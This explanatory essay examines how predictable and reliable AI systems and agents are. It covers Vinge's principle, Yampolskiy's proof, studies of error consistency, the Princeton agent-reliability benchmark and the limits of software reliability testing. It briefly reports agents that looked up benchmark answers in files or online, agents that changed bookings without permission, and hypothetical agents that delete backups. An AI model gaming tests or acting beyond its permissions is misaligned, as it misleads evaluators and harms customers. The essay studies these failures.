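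*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's chess moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. The principle excludes simpler games such as noughts and crosses, where even a supercomputer cannot beat a child who has mastered the game. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who wrote about how hard it is for authors to imagine minds greater than their own. *Vingean uncertainty* is the state of mind of someone watching a more intelligent agent, who becomes less sure of its next action but more sure of the outcome.

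A thought experiment shows how a skilled machine's unpredictability differs from randomness. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator estimates how likely it is to make each legal move. A second machine picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would give Deep Blue in that position. In any given position, she is equally unsure of either machine's next move, yet she expects Deep Blue to beat a grandmaster and the random machine to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she has probably missed something good about it, whereas an unlikely move by the random machine is probably bad.

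Chess ratings put a number on this sort of confidence. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and an advantage of 800 gives about 0.99. So the stronger player should collect about 91 points from a hundred games at the smaller advantage, even if no spectator can name a single move beforehand.

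An expected score does not show how often a player will lose. A player can score 91 points in 100 games with 91 wins and 9 defeats, or with 82 wins, 18 draws and no defeats. The difference matters to anyone who needs the player not to lose. An expected score is also only as reliable as the past results it is based on. Ratings work because players have met many opponents under the same rules, which provides plenty of results to learn from.

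### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that we can prove that some machines are unpredictable. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take to reach its goals, even if we know what the goals are. His proof concerns a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. It runs as follows:

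1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The third step is the weak one, because a person might make the predictions with help. One reader of the Arbital entry objects that somebody could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. That would take absurdly long, and Arbital's principle covers only people working without a machine. But a computer can do the same calculations quickly, and Turing observed that one digital computer can mimic another if it has enough speed and storage. Suppose a company's language model always gives the same output for the same input. Someone there could predict its answer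 to a customer's question, without becoming any smarter, by running a second copy and reading the result before anybody relied on it.

Running a copy of a system to predict what it will do is much less helpful when the system is an agent. The copy would have to receive the same web pages, prices and emails in the same order as the original, and some of those do not exist until the original has acted.

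The proof is also consistent with people predicting many of a superintelligence's decisions, as long as nobody can predict them all. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* reflects this limit with the phrase "all actions of a smarter agent". A chess beginner can predict a world champion's move when only one is legal, and can often guess that the champion will take an undefended queen. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions better than chance. He also reports others' suggestions about what we could foresee, such as Michael Nielsen's proposal to start by excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid.

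Yampolskiy supports his view by citing Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in some particular way. But engineers do not need such a method. They can write an individual program so that they can prove what they need to know about it. This is harder with learned systems, because nobody designs their inner workings to make a proof easy.

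People can show that a machine is safe by showing that everything it might do is acceptable, even if nobody knows which of those things it will do. The owner of a chess program may be unable to predict any of its moves but can be sure that it won't empty a bank account, because it has no connection to one. Yampolskiy's proof therefore doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though he thinks people can still make AI safer. His case is stronger when a system has wide access to the world, because its owner may overlook a harmful option, and a very capable system might find one that no human had considered.

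The proof has little bearing on today's failures. A language model that misreads the date on an invoice is unpredictable, but not because it is more intelligent than we are. The error also brings the accounts department no benefit, whereas Deep Blue's programmers got a stronger player in return for losing the ability to predict its moves.

### Where the comparison with chess fails

Deep Blue's programmers had two advantages that the makers of a general-purpose agent lack. They knew exactly the goal of the machine's search, because the rules of chess define a win and they had written the search themselves. Chess is also closed, so no move could affect anything outside the game.

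Wiener described what could happen without the first advantage. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. The makers of such a machine would have to train it on war games, since a few real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt making unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In both cases, a more capable machine would make the bad result more certain because it would pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

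In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, a toaster's designers think about bread and how it reacts to heat. Cloth put in the toaster may catch fire because the designers never considered it. A general AI would work in thousands of settings, including some that no human had ever encountered, so its designers could not consider each one or check how the system would behave there. They would have to verify what it was trying to do instead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare them to an engineer who promises that his aeroplane will be very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They admit that this sounds bad but doubt that anybody could offer a different kind of guarantee for such a system.

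Deep Blue's programmers could verify that much by reading their own code. The makers of a learned system cannot, because nobody wrote down what it learned. They can observe how it behaves in tests, but testing it with bread may tell them nothing about how it will behave with cloth.

Chess also differs from most work in that only the result of the game counts. An agent that has to reduce a company's storage bill could do so by deleting the backups, but its owner would not consider that a success. The owner doesn't need to know which files the agent will compress or in what order, but does need to be confident that it will leave the backups alone.

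People affected by a machine's decisions may need to predict more about what it will do than its owner does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that judges follow precedent partly so that people can sign contracts knowing how a court will treat them. They think learned systems that take over jobs with social consequences should be predictable in the same way. A bank may only need to know that about 2% of the borrowers its system approves will default. But an applicant saving for a house needs to know what the system will count as a good application, which they can't learn from the default rate.

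### Are models' errors systematic or scattered?

An error is easier to plan around if it happens every time. Hägele and colleagues, who worked through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied whether models tend to repeat their mistakes or make different ones on each attempt. They divided error into *bias*, which is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much its results differ between attempts.

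The two imaginary agents that each scored 80% on a hundred tasks show how this works. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let *p* be the probability of success on a task. The expected squared distance from a perfect result is 1 − *p*, and it splits into squared bias and variance:

1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the variance summed over all the tasks, divided by the total error. Agent A always fails the same twenty tasks, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. Each task contributes 0.04 of squared bias and 0.16 of variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8. When results can only be a pass or a fail, error-incoherence is the chance that a failure, picked at random, would turn into a success if the agent tried the same task again.

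The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. They used a similar formula based on probabilities for the multiple-choice questions. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on nearly every attempt.

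Errors were more scattered on questions that took the models longer to reason about, and on software repairs that took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were considerably more scattered.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that result. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal nothing about the models. The experiment can't rule this out. The cause matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a second attempt is likely to repeat a mistake, because the association exists either way.

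The effect of model size on consistency varied with the task and its difficulty. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors on easy questions became more systematic, while their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as scattered or became more so, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which left their errors more scattered.

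The paper's abstract emphasizes the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM argues that this misrepresents mixed results. He points to another model family, Gemma 3, whose error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

He also objects that error-incoherence, as a share of the error, can be high even when the error itself is tiny. Under the pass-or-fail formula, for example, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an error-incoherence of 0.99, which is higher than agent B's, although it fails only a twentieth as often. "Incoherent" is a misleading word for such an agent. Someone replying to RobertM on behalf of the researchers largely accepted the complaint about the word, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency"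 as a more exact name, and conceded that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. Another critic argues, in *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, that scattered errors have at least three causes, each needing its own remedy.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had not seriously rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that systematic error will come to dominate as models improve. We therefore can't infer from their results how often a model will have the wrong goal.

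Averaging reduces scattered errors. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging ten answers left about a tenth of it. The bias did not change, so a model that consistently misunderstood a question would still get it wrong after 32 attempts. Averaging is much harder for an agent than for a model that answers questions, because an agent usually can't undo an action, such as sending a customer the wrong refund, and repeat it.

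## How is the reliability of a learned system measured?

Suppose two agents attempt the same hundred tasks. The first always succeeds at the same sixty and always fails the other forty. The second has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both have an average accuracy of 60%, but scores based on repeated attempts at each task can distinguish them.

Let *p* be the probability that an agent succeeds at a task, and suppose its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is *pass@k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *pass^k*:

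pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*.

*Outcome consistency* is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for a task that always ends the same way and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. An agent's score on each measure is its average over all tasks.

| Agent | Average accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Erratic | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 | 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 | 0.2² = 0.04 |

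A laboratory that wants one good idea from five attempts should prefer the erratic agent, provided someone can recognise the good idea. An airline should prefer the steady one, because five customers who make the same request should all get the right refund.

pass@k is the older measure. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in their 2024 paper on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Nobody can work out pass^k from average accuracy alone. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time overall can have a pass^5 anywhere between 0.08 and 0.60.

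### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure more than repeatability. They looked at how engineers judge equipment in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and settled on four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. "Predictability" here means how well an agent's stated confidence forecasts its success. They measure the four dimensions with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

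Rabanser and colleagues offer their twelve metrics as a provisional way to compare agents. None is a reliability function like the one engineers use for pumps. That would require an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and the researchers argue that agents do not yet have any of these. An overall score of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean an 89% probability of any particular outcome.

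The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran as an agent on two sets of tasks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and only an exact answer counts. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

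τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, so the Princeton team used the other 26. Such errors distort more than accuracy. If an agent solves a task and reports high confidence, but the answer key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident.

The researchers ran each task five times under normal conditions. They also ran the tasks with reworded requests, with faults in the agent's tools and with changed data formats. They set the temperature to zero on models that allowed it, so most of the remaining variation on those models should come from sources such as rounding.

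The team also had to stop agents from finding the answers to GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the study, a folder that agents could open contained a file with the correct answer. Some agents went to websites with copies of the answers. For the final version, the team removed the answers from the files and blocked the common copies, which is one reason to prefer its figures to the earlier ones.

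### Does the agent do the same thing twice?

Another reason is a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency, which gave no credit for partial consistency. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first preprint, reported scores from 30% to 75% based on that formula, and people still repeat that range.

The preprint's score was meant to compare how much a task's results varied with how much they could have varied. The preprint estimated the variance by dividing by one less than the number of runs, then divided that estimate by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, this ratio is 5/4 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting it from 1 gives a negative number, which the software replaced with zero. A task that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded twice.

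The corrected formula is

1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) = (2*p̂* − 1)².

It gives 0.36 for four successes out of five and 0.04 for two out of five. Princeton University credits Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado with independently finding the mistake. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents' scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two sets of tasks. The new formula gives higher scores to the same results, so the rise from the old range is not evidence that agents became more consistent.

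The corrected score is still too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but in five runs it will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, so its average score will be 0.2. With three runs, the average is 0.33.

That matters because the τ-bench figures appear to come from three runs per task, although the paper gives five. The three agents in the table further down have accuracies of 79.5%, 60.3% and 20.5%. Three runs of 26 tasks make 78 attempts, and the accuracies match 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives any of those percentages.

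Outcome consistency also misses some inconsistency that users would notice. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. The formula Rabanser and colleagues use would give the chatbot a perfect score of 1, because it treats all ten wrong answers as the same outcome. They nevertheless suggest that a test of outcome consistency would have exposed the problem.

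Two further metrics compare the actions an agent takes. Suppose an agent fills an order by checking the stock, charging the card and shipping the goods. On a second run, it charges the card before checking the stock. Both orders arrive, but if something had interrupted the second run halfway, the customer might have paid for goods the shop didn't have.

One metric compares how often each type of action occurs, regardless of order, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. These two runs contain the same three actions, so they score 1. The other metric counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. These runs need two substitutions in a sequence of three, so they score 0.33.

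Across the 15 agents, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in planning, since agents reliably choose similar actions but vary when they take them. Some of the gap is inevitable, because two runs with the same sequence of actions must also have the same mix, but the reverse isn't true.

The last consistency metric concerns resources such as money and time. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the average, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV). The score is e^(−CV), using the average CV over all resources. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scores 0.61 on GAIA, so its resource use typically varied between runs by about half the average. An office could tolerate that variation in a small bill, but it would be a nuisance for a company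 that promises its customers a reply within a minute.

### What happens when the conditions change?

Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 60% to 51% scores 0.85.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers had the OpenAI model GPT-4o rewrite each request five times the way hurried people type, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. To test the effect of the environment, they changed the format of the data but not its content, so a departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM. To test the effect of faults, they made one in five of the agent's tool calls hit a problem such as a timeout or a server error.

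Most agents scored close to 1 for both faults and changed formats. The fault test seems to have been mild, however. In the outline of the code that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software retries a troubled call up to three times before it returns an error, with a 30%, then a 50%, then a 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that end in an error is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

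or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls per task would meet an error in roughly one task out of five. There was at least one exception to the high scores even so. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the dashboard's page on GAIA, shows that GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its normal accuracy in the fault test.

Rewording the tasks caused more problems, with scores on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1. Most recent models lost little accuracy on the reworded τ-bench tasks. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline's booking system allows only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and each later step depends on what that search finds. If they are right, a company that tests its agent on tightly structured tasks may overestimate how well the agent will handle open-ended ones.

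These changes all imitate ordinary variation and accidents, so they don't show how an agent would cope with someone trying to make it fail.

### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They used the ratings to measure the agent's calibration and its *discrimination*, which is whether its confidence is higher on tasks it succeeds at than on tasks it fails.

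For calibration, they sorted the tasks into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that succeeded. They averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtracted the result from 1. For discrimination, they paired every success with every failure and calculated the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random ratings would score about 0.5.

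An agent can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two agents each succeed at 60 tasks out of 100. The first reports 60% confidence every time, so its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help users choose which results to check. The second reports 95% confidence after each success and 85% after each failure. It is badly overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.63, but its discrimination is perfect. Once users notice the pattern, they can accept every result rated 95% and check the rest.

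The third predictability metric is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. Rabanser and colleagues include it because it penalises both kinds of fault. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), which they subtract from 1 so that higher is better. The agent that always reports 60% scores 0.76 and the one with perfect discrimination scores 0.71, although the second is more useful for deciding what to check. On the dashboard, every agent's overall predictability score equals its Brier score, so the overall score could improve while the agent's discrimination got worse.

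Asking for confidence after the task also limits how the ratings can be used. They can help someone decide whether to accept an answer, but they come too late to help someone decide whether to let the agent send a refund, unless the refund waits for approval.

A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, objected to using self-reported confidence at all, because language models are known to rate themselves inaccurately and their ratings can depend on how the question is phrased. The reviewer preferred a measure based on the model's internal probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues reply in the final version that customers of commercial models usually can't see those probabilities. Training a separate program to predict failures takes labelled examples, and paying another model to judge each result adds cost and delay. For these customers, the agent's own rating may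 be the only cheap warning available, so its accuracy is worth measuring.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot had given no sign that its answer might be wrong, and a warning would have helped the passenger.

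### Safety

For the safety metrics, GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules. On τ-bench, these included changing a booking without permission, charging the wrong amount and failing to check a customer's identity. A violation counts even if it does no harm. For example, skipping the identity check counts even when the customer turns out to be the account holder, because the next customer might not be.

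*Compliance* is the share of tasks with no violation. *Harm severity* covers only the tasks with a violation. It takes the worst one in each, weights it at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and subtracts the average weight from 1, so a higher score means milder violations. The combined safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity).

The researchers leave the combined safety score out of their overall average because averaging could obscure a rare catastrophe, but the safety score can obscure one too. An agent that wipes the customer database in one task out of a hundred and behaves perfectly in the rest scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Anyone choosing an agent should therefore read the records of its worst violations as well as the score.

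Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that small Anthropic model from March 2024 a compliance score of 0.36. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the newer model 0.94. Violations became much rarer but not much milder, since the harm severity score (higher is milder) rose only from 0.30 to 0.40. A score of 0.40 implies an average weight of 0.6, somewhat worse than medium. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most violations were of low to moderate severity, though GPT-5.5 committed so few that one or two severe ones could explain the score.

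The PREreview reviewer pointed out that these figures depend on how well GPT-4o judges harm, which the study did not establish. Rabanser and colleagues accept this as a limitation and plan to have people validate the judgments.

### What improved and what barely did

The next table compares Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The τ-bench figures for GPT-5.2 are from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

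| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GAIA | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy, τ-bench | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency, GAIA | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency, τ-bench | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration, GAIA | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Calibration, τ-bench | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination, GAIA | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Discrimination, τ-bench | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
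| Compliance, τ-bench | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude from all 15 models that calibration and rule-keeping improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination improved little. The three models in the table mostly fit this pattern, though two of the trends need careful interpretation.

An overconfident agent becomes better calibrated simply by succeeding more often. If an agent always reported 88% confidence on τ-bench and its accuracy rose from 20.5% to 79.5%, its calibration would rise from about 0.33 to 0.92, even though it had learned nothing about its own limits. That is close to the difference between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. On GAIA, an agent that always reported 75% would match both models' calibration. GPT-5.2 is better evidence of real progress. It succeeded on only a third of GAIA questions but had a calibration of 0.81, so its average confidence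 must have been well below 75%.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models to be less overconfident, but they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret. On GAIA, one model, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, was consistently less confident than its results justified.

**Consistency.** The study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to do a task. Weak agents may also be consistent because they fail so often, since an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, so an agent with average accuracy *a* must have a consistency score of at least (2*a* − 1)². On GAIA, that minimum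 is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku is fairer on τ-bench, because GPT-5.5's success rate there equals Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate, which gives them the same minimum. GPT-5.5 is slightly more consistent, by the equivalent of about two tasks out of 26. This comparison is no evidence that being small makes an agent more consistent, but it suggests that two years of progress made little difference to consistency on this test.

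Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79% of the questions correctly, but its discrimination was 0.57, the lowest of all 15 agents. Its ratings were therefore of very little help to users in finding its wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues think discrimination may be easier on τ-bench because the simulated customer's replies give the agent a clue about whether it has succeeded.

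The study's main finding is that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. The dashboard's overall score is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. It ranges from 0.69 for the agent with the lowest accuracy (16.7%) to 0.87 for an agent with higher accuracy (74.6%). GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench, according to its page on Princeton University's *Agent*. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than the others, but their gain in reliability was also smaller than their gain in accuracy.

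Whether an increase from 0.69 to 0.87 is small depends partly on the scale. Almost every agent is close to the maximum for robustness, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. The gap between the agents' score and a perfect score fell by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Rabanser and colleagues calculated from the preprint's results that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

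The PREreview reviewer, who otherwise praised the study, questioned the equal weights. A financial firm might care far more about broken rules than about variable running costs, while a research assistant's users might have the opposite priorities. The reviewer also asked whether some metrics overlap, which would make the average count the same strength twice. The separate scores are more informative than the average for someone choosing an agent.

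Two sets of tasks are also a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and 26 airline tasks are few for comparing models whose scores are close. For each set, the researchers used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might give different results. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results don't show how reliable later models are.

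### Is consistency always a good thing?

One objection to this approach is that people don't always want consistency. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would do its job badly. They answer that users can weight each metric to suit the task, or leave it out.

They could have made a stronger reply, because the objection hardly applies to outcome consistency. That metric measures whether an agent succeeds each time, not whether it produces the same text, so an assistant that wrote a different good story on every attempt would score 1. A novelist has no reason to want an assistant whose stories are sometimes good and sometimes unreadable.

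The objection does apply to the metrics that compare sequences of actions. An agent that can reach the same result by several routes may cope better when one of them is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving those metrics out where flexibility matters. The objection also applies to jobs where one success is enough, such as the laboratory's search for a good idea. Pass@k is the better measure for such jobs.

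### Will capability make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the steady and erratic agents do, so reliability needs its own measurement. Another objection is that this is unnecessary because sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always reports complete confidence. But they say this is true only at the limit, and that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

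At least for consistency, the objection is partly right well before agents become perfect. The minimum outcome consistency score is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Two agents that each succeed 99% of the time can't differ much in consistency because they have so few failures to distribute.

High accuracy on a test doesn't guarantee high accuracy in use. The most accurate agent on the GAIA benchmark lost 12% of its accuracy when the requests were reworded. High test accuracy also doesn't limit the harm from the remaining failures.

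According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that works unsupervised where mistakes are serious must be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before its users can stop worrying about which tasks it will fail. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. The accuracy required depends on how much damage a failure does, and the refund agent needed only 98.1% to break even.

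## How much testing does a claim of reliability need?

A test of a hundred tasks can't distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 uses from one that fails once in 100,000, because both will probably get all hundred right. The number of successes in a row needed to support a claim of reliability can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *f* on each use, independently of earlier uses. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A tester who sees *n* successes and no failures can rule out any value of *f* that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest failure rate the tester can't rule out is the solution of

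(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of trials. To show that a failure rate is below some target, a tester therefore needs about three divided by the target rate in trials, all without a failure.

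| Claim | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean run needed |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent breaks even | 1.9% of refunds | about 160 refunds |
| The Sizewell B protection software meets its requirement | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| An agent is 99.999% reliable | 1 in 100,000 uses | 300,000 uses |
| Flight-control software meets its requirement | 1 in 10⁹ hours | 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years |

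The 1% figure is a bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that passes 300 trials without a failure may fail far less than 1% of the time, or it may fail more often and have been lucky. A system with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. A company that tests twenty such systems should expect about one to pass, so the strength of the evidence from a clean run depends on how many other systems the company tried.

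Good systems often fail the test too. A refund agent that is right 99.5% of the time is well above break-even, but it has only about a 45% chance of handling 160 refunds without a mistake. The office can plan a longer test that allows some mistakes. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so a test that allows one wrong refund needs about 250 refunds. With two failures the bound is about 6.3/*n*.

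Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to calculate the chance that the system will keep working. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they find that after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. This method and the rule of three usually agree to within a factor of ten, and both require an impossible amount of testing for flight-control software.

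### Why testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait more than 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

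Even if each fix makes a program more reliable, the remaining bugs can take too long to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that it would take about 340,000 years to appear.

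Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. They cite evidence that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But testers can't confirm that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. If the engineers then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure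 rate more than 300 times too low.

Extreme reliability is easier to test in a system that people use rarely but can test quickly. For a system that receives one input a day, Butler and Finelli's 1.1 million years of testing falls to 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. Language models could also be tested faster than they are used, because a company can run thousands of test conversations at once. But somebody must judge whether each result is right, which Butler and Finelli note can take longer than producing it. At one minute per refund, checking 300,000 test refunds would take a person 5,000 hours.

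Neither paper claims that extremely reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year. Their point is that nobody could have known this before the switches had been in use for a long time, unless other evidence made up for the lack of testing. They consider several kinds:

- **A good track record.** If a company's last ten projects all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will too is 11/12. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target, which is far too high for an aircraft.
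- **Mathematical proof.** Engineers can prove that a program matches a formal description. The proof may contain a mistake, or the description may be wrong about the world.
- **Cautious design.** A simple system that differs only slightly from a trusted one is less likely to contain surprises, but nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

Combining these kinds of evidence with testing helps, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it doesn't help nearly enough. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. For example, under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection therefore had to have a separate safety mechanism.

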